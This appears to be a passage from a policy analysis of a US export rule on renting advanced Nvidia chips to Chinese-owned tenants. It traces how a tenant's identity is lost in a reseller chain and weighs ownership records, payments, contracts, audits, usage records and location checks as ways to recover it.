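Nvidia has also reportedly begun requiring neoclouds to provide a list of their customers, and the capacity each one needs, before it allocates any chips. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the original report by The Information. Nvidia has not published the requirement and declined to comment on it. If the report is right, Nvidia now asks for more than BIS, which requires suppliers to examine the data centre's checks but not to collect customers' names.

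The lists would help Nvidia most with large clusters, where a tenant usually signs up before the chips arrive. They are less useful for capacity that a neocloud sells after delivery, and the name on the list may be a reseller's. According to the same report, Nvidia can take back chips if a data centre falls behind schedule, which suggests that, besides export control, it wants to avoid wasting scarce chips on neoclouds with no real customers.

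### B300s for sale and a small fall in rents

Chips intended for Chinese tenants began to appear on the market. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) relays another CNBC report, from 25 November, that sellers had proposed deals for thousands of B300s. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart and the only named source of CNBC's three, said the surge came directly from the rule, and that one seller had told GPU Mart so. The other two sources said the chips had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies.

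Duhamel sees many offers but also benefits from publicity about them, and several brokers may be advertising the same servers. 5,000 B300s would cost about $260 million at the price Datasection agreed for its Sydney servers, but they would equal only 2 per cent of the cluster that ByteDance was reportedly due to rent from Oracle.

Data-centre operators in Asia were looking for American tenants. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story, quotes Ronit Jain, head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for AI computing power. On Liquid Compute's index, the rent for a B300 fell 7 per cent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

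How much of that fall the rule caused is unclear, because rents had already been dropping during October and BIS announced the rule only about a week before the second figure. The index comes from one young company, though the company says it tracks more than 200 data-centre companies. Even after the fall, the rent was 58 per cent higher than a year earlier, when it was $4.55.

These prices suggest that some operators could lose a Chinese tenant and earn more from a new one. Datasection's contract for Sydney works out at about $3.39 per B300 per hour, less than half the index price. An operator with 10,000 chips would have to offer new tenants a discount, and the index may reflect smaller or shorter rentals, but the gap between the two prices is large. The operators most at risk have large debts and chips that are not yet running.

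Share prices moved more than rents did. Faisal reports that shares in two neoclouds, Nebius and CoreWeave, had fallen by 26.7 and 19.9 per cent since 13 November, the day after Huang resigned. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* notes that investors were also beginning to doubt that the AI boom could continue at its current pace. The investment bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in 2027. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, expected strong results because demand far exceeded supply. If Kress is right, Nvidia can sell most of the affected chips to other buyers.

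Some displaced chips could also end up in China. Stan mentions a newspaper reporter who found B300 servers on sale in Shenzhen. One vendor there told the reporter that Russians and Iranians bought Nvidia chips too. Those servers may have arrived long before the rule, but an owner in Malaysia that can no longer rent to its Chinese tenant has a new reason to sell quickly, and a smuggler may offer the best price.

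### China's companies and government respond

On 2 December Reuters reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) attributes this to four people familiar with the matter. Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives* adds that Tencent was considering moving up to half of its planned spending on renting and buying Nvidia hardware. Tencent had intended to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027. The three companies had not settled on final amounts because they were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

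They may have trouble spending the money at home. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has had difficulty expanding, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers. According to Holland & Knight, BIS's November rule also tightened the licence requirements for factories that make or package advanced chips for designers without approved or authorised status. The rule therefore made it harder for Chinese companies both to rent Nvidia chips and to have substitutes made abroad.

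The Chinese government responded on 17 November, when a commerce ministry spokesperson said China "will take countermeasures" if the United States insists on going its own way (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and departing from an understanding between the two countries' leaders, but also called for consultation. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promised "necessary measures" the same day.

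Neither ministry said what the measures would be. China could restrict rare earth exports again, as it did before the one-year truce, and that would hurt American industry far more than losing some cloud customers. But China's conditional wording left room to negotiate over how BIS enforced the rule. Chinese technology companies were also waiting to learn how BIS would enforce it.

### A chain with one reseller

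BIS, chip sellers and operators can enforce the rule only if they find out who is renting the chips. Suppose in 2027 a Norwegian company owns and runs 2,000 B200s near Oslo. It rents 1,000 of them to a reseller in Tokyo. The reseller rents 400 of those to a company in Singapore and the rest to Japanese firms. A Cayman Islands company owns the Singapore company, and an AI developer in Shanghai owns the Cayman company.

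The 400 chips have an aggregate TPP of 14.4 million, so the rental needs a licence. The Norwegian owner doesn't know this because it has dealt only with a Japanese customer.

### Ownership records

The reseller can start with Singapore's company register, which lists the tenant's directors and shareholders. This would lead it to the Cayman company, but the public cannot freely inspect that company's shareholder register. The reseller would have to ask the tenant for documents and decide whether to believe them. An ownership record also names only the legal owner, who may be holding the shares for someone else, and does not show who uses the chips.

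The Megaspeed case shows how much the result can vary with the records checked. Nvidia's check of the shareholders was accurate but did not reveal that Alibaba was a customer. Also looking up the equipment that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary had pledged to Apex, Alibaba's Singapore company, would have given a good clue about the tenant.

These checks intrude least on the privacy of large companies, because much of the information is already public. They intrude more on individual shareholders, who may have to give a foreign cloud company their passports and home addresses.

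### Payment trails

A seller or lender can also ask where the buyer's money comes from. This works well for big clusters, because few neoclouds can buy thousands of chips without outside funding. In the Datasection and Megaspeed cases, advance payments were a clearer sign of a large tenant than the buyer's ownership was.

The real user is harder to verify in small and medium rentals. In the Norwegian chain, the tenant pays the Tokyo reseller from a Singapore bank account, and the reseller pays the owner from its own account in Japan. The owner receives one monthly payment for 1,000 chips, which combines the tenant's money with the Japanese firms' money. Only the reseller's bank could link that payment to the Singapore account, and only the tenant's bank could link that account to Shanghai.

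Banks cannot normally give such records to a chip seller, because the records reveal a company's prices, suppliers and finances. A lender can demand information as a condition of the loan, which makes lenders unusually effective at checking tenants. Macquarie, for example, made Nscale monitor ByteDance's subsidiary. Lenders can also stop a project by withdrawing credit, as some of Aolani's bankers have done.

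### Contract terms that bind resellers

The Norwegian owner could require the reseller to check who owns its customers, pass on their names and get permission before anyone resells the capacity again. It could also reserve the right to inspect the reseller's records and cut off a tenant. Requiring the names from the reseller is the most direct way to get the missing one, because the reseller already has it.

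A contract clause gives the owner a remedy if the reseller breaks its promise, but does not show whether the reseller is complying. Anthropic's terms, for example, did not stop a Chinese chip-design centre from buying access to Claude through an intermediary. A chip owner may not want to discover a breach, because it would lose a paying customer.

Resellers have a commercial reason to object. If the Tokyo company gives the Norwegian owner its customer list, the owner can offer those customers a lower price directly. A neutral auditor could hold the names and tell the owner only how many chips each tenant uses and the country of its parent company. That would give the owner enough information to apply for a licence.

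### Audits

An auditor can compare contracts, invoices, login accounts and servers, and so catch a reseller that has reported 20 small customers but invoices a single large one. The result holds only for the day of the audit, since a new tenant could arrive a week later. An auditor may also be less thorough when the company being audited chooses and pays them.

Megaspeed is a discouraging example. Neither the BIS visit in 2024 nor Nvidia's own visits publicly established where Megaspeed's chips had gone, and even a complete count of the chips could not have shown who was renting them remotely.

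The outside investigation that Nscale commissioned into ByteDance and its subsidiary is closer to what the November rule requires, but Nscale already knew who its tenant was. In the Norwegian chain, an auditor in Oslo would find 2,000 chips and a valid contract with a Japanese company. Only an audit in Tokyo would identify the tenant, and that auditor would also see the records of Japanese firms with no connection to China.

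### Usage records

Without reading a tenant's data, an operator can get some evidence of whether the tenant is training a model or running a finished one from records of power use and network traffic that it can already collect. When 400 chips train a model together, they exchange results at every step, so they tend to work and pause in unison for weeks. They also periodically save a copy of the model and everything needed to resume training, which can exceed 10 terabytes for a trillion-parameter model. Chips that run a finished model work in smaller groups that answer separate requests, and they are often busier when users are awake.

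In the Norwegian chain, such records could expose a false claim by the reseller. If the reseller said it had dozens of small customers but the records showed 400 of the chips working together on one job, the owner would have good reason to ask who was using them. The owner could also calculate the most computing a tenant could have done. At the efficiency assumed in the first section, 400 B200s would need more than ten months to finish the illustrative training run of 10^25 operations.

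The records are less reliable for showing what the work is for. Developers now do much of their training by having a model produce many trial answers and then rewarding the good ones, and producing the answers looks like ordinary use. A large scientific simulation can look like training. Splitting a run between data centres, which Tan warns about, would hide its size, although slow links between the sites would make it less efficient.

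Usage records also pose the greatest risk to privacy. Even without seeing any content, an operator could learn from them when a customer had started a large training run, which would be valuable information to a competitor. Inspecting the model or its data would be far more intrusive. Some Nvidia chips can encrypt a tenant's work so that the operator cannot read it, but this doesn't hide how much power the chips draw.

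There is little public evidence from real rentals, and no published account gives the results of the monitoring that Macquarie required of Nscale. The November rule still exempts recommender systems, which requires telling them apart from other workloads. Will DePue's method infers from a finished model which chips it was trained on, so it may help investigators but comes too late to help an operator.

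### Why a location check cannot reveal a remote tenant

A location check tests whether a chip is where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Oslo gets the reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 8,000 kilometres away, would take at least 80 milliseconds. A slow reply is less informative because an ordinary network delay could have caused it, and a chip that is switched off or disconnected doesn't reply.

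In December 2025 Nvidia described optional monitoring software that could estimate a chip's location from such delays. If operators used it, it could help detect the kind of smuggling that BIS suspects in the Megaspeed case. A location check might also have flagged the GB300 rack that Bloomberg found in Shanghai when the rack moved or stopped responding.

The location check would not have helped with INF Tech or ByteDance, because in a remote rental the chips stay where they should be. The check measures the distance between the trusted server and the chip, while the tenant logs in over a separate connection. All 400 chips in the Norwegian chain would reply from Oslo, just as they would if the tenant were a Norwegian hospital.

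The operator could instead try to locate the tenant from its internet address or connection delay. But if the Shanghai developer logs in through an ordinary server in Singapore, the operator will see a connection from Singapore. Even the engineer's real location wouldn't show whether the rule applies, because that depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. A location check could flag a Norwegian company's employee who logs in from a hotel in Shanghai and miss an employee of the Shanghai developer who works in Singapore.

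The loss of privacy is small, since the owner already knows where its data centre is. Owners may still worry that software that reports to Nvidia could reveal other information or let someone disable their chips.

### Where the information is lost

The table traces each piece of information through the Norwegian chain.

| Information | Who has it | Where it is lost | What could recover it |
|---|---|---|---|
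| The Shanghai parent | The tenant | At the reseller, if it accepts the Singapore registration | Ownership documents, or a large payment from the parent |
| The tenant's name | The reseller | Between the reseller and the owner | A contract term, or an audit in Tokyo |
| The source of the money | The tenant's bank | When the reseller pays the owner from its own account | The reseller's and tenant's bank records |
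| The number of chips the tenant uses | The reseller | Between the reseller and the owner, who has rented out a block of 1,000 | Usage records matched to the reseller's invoices |
| The type of work | The tenant | At the owner, if it keeps no usage records | Power and network records, with some uncertainty |
| The chips' location | The owner | Not lost | An inspection or a location check |

Most of the information about the real user is lost at the reseller. If the reseller is honest, a contract requiring it to check and report its customers solves most of the problem at little cost. If it is dishonest, the owner's best chance is to notice that the usage records don't match what the reseller has said. The owner cannot discover the Shanghai parent on its own, and Nvidia, which sold the chips, is one step further from the user.

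### BIS's staff and its reach abroad

BIS has few people to do this work. In 2023, a single BIS export control officer, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia. Congressional auditors had found that the agency had too few resources to oversee hardware exports before it took on rentals. It now also has to review licence applications for large Chinese tenants worldwide and for shipments to five more countries. Operators may wait a long time for an answer if BIS checks each tenant properly, but a faster review will have to rely on what operators write on the form.

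Outside the United States, BIS also needs help from local authorities to search an office in Tokyo or make a Norwegian company hand over its records. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Malaysia has been more cooperative, and CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported its position on 18 November, before the rule took effect. The country has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021, so it has a strong interest in keeping its supply of American chips.

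On 1 December Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of buyers so that customs officers could record the equipment and notice if anyone shipped it elsewhere. BIS will collect many of those names through licence applications and monthly reports, though it normally has to keep licence applications confidential. Even a complete list of buyers would not show who rents computing power from them.

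BIS has much more power over Nvidia and the few companies that build servers around its chips than over cloud operators abroad. If these suppliers refuse to sell to operators that won't identify their tenants, BIS doesn't need its own inspectors in places like Oslo. The threat of losing future chips works well on a neocloud that wants to grow, but less well on an operator that already has all the chips it needs and a Chinese tenant under contract for the next five years.
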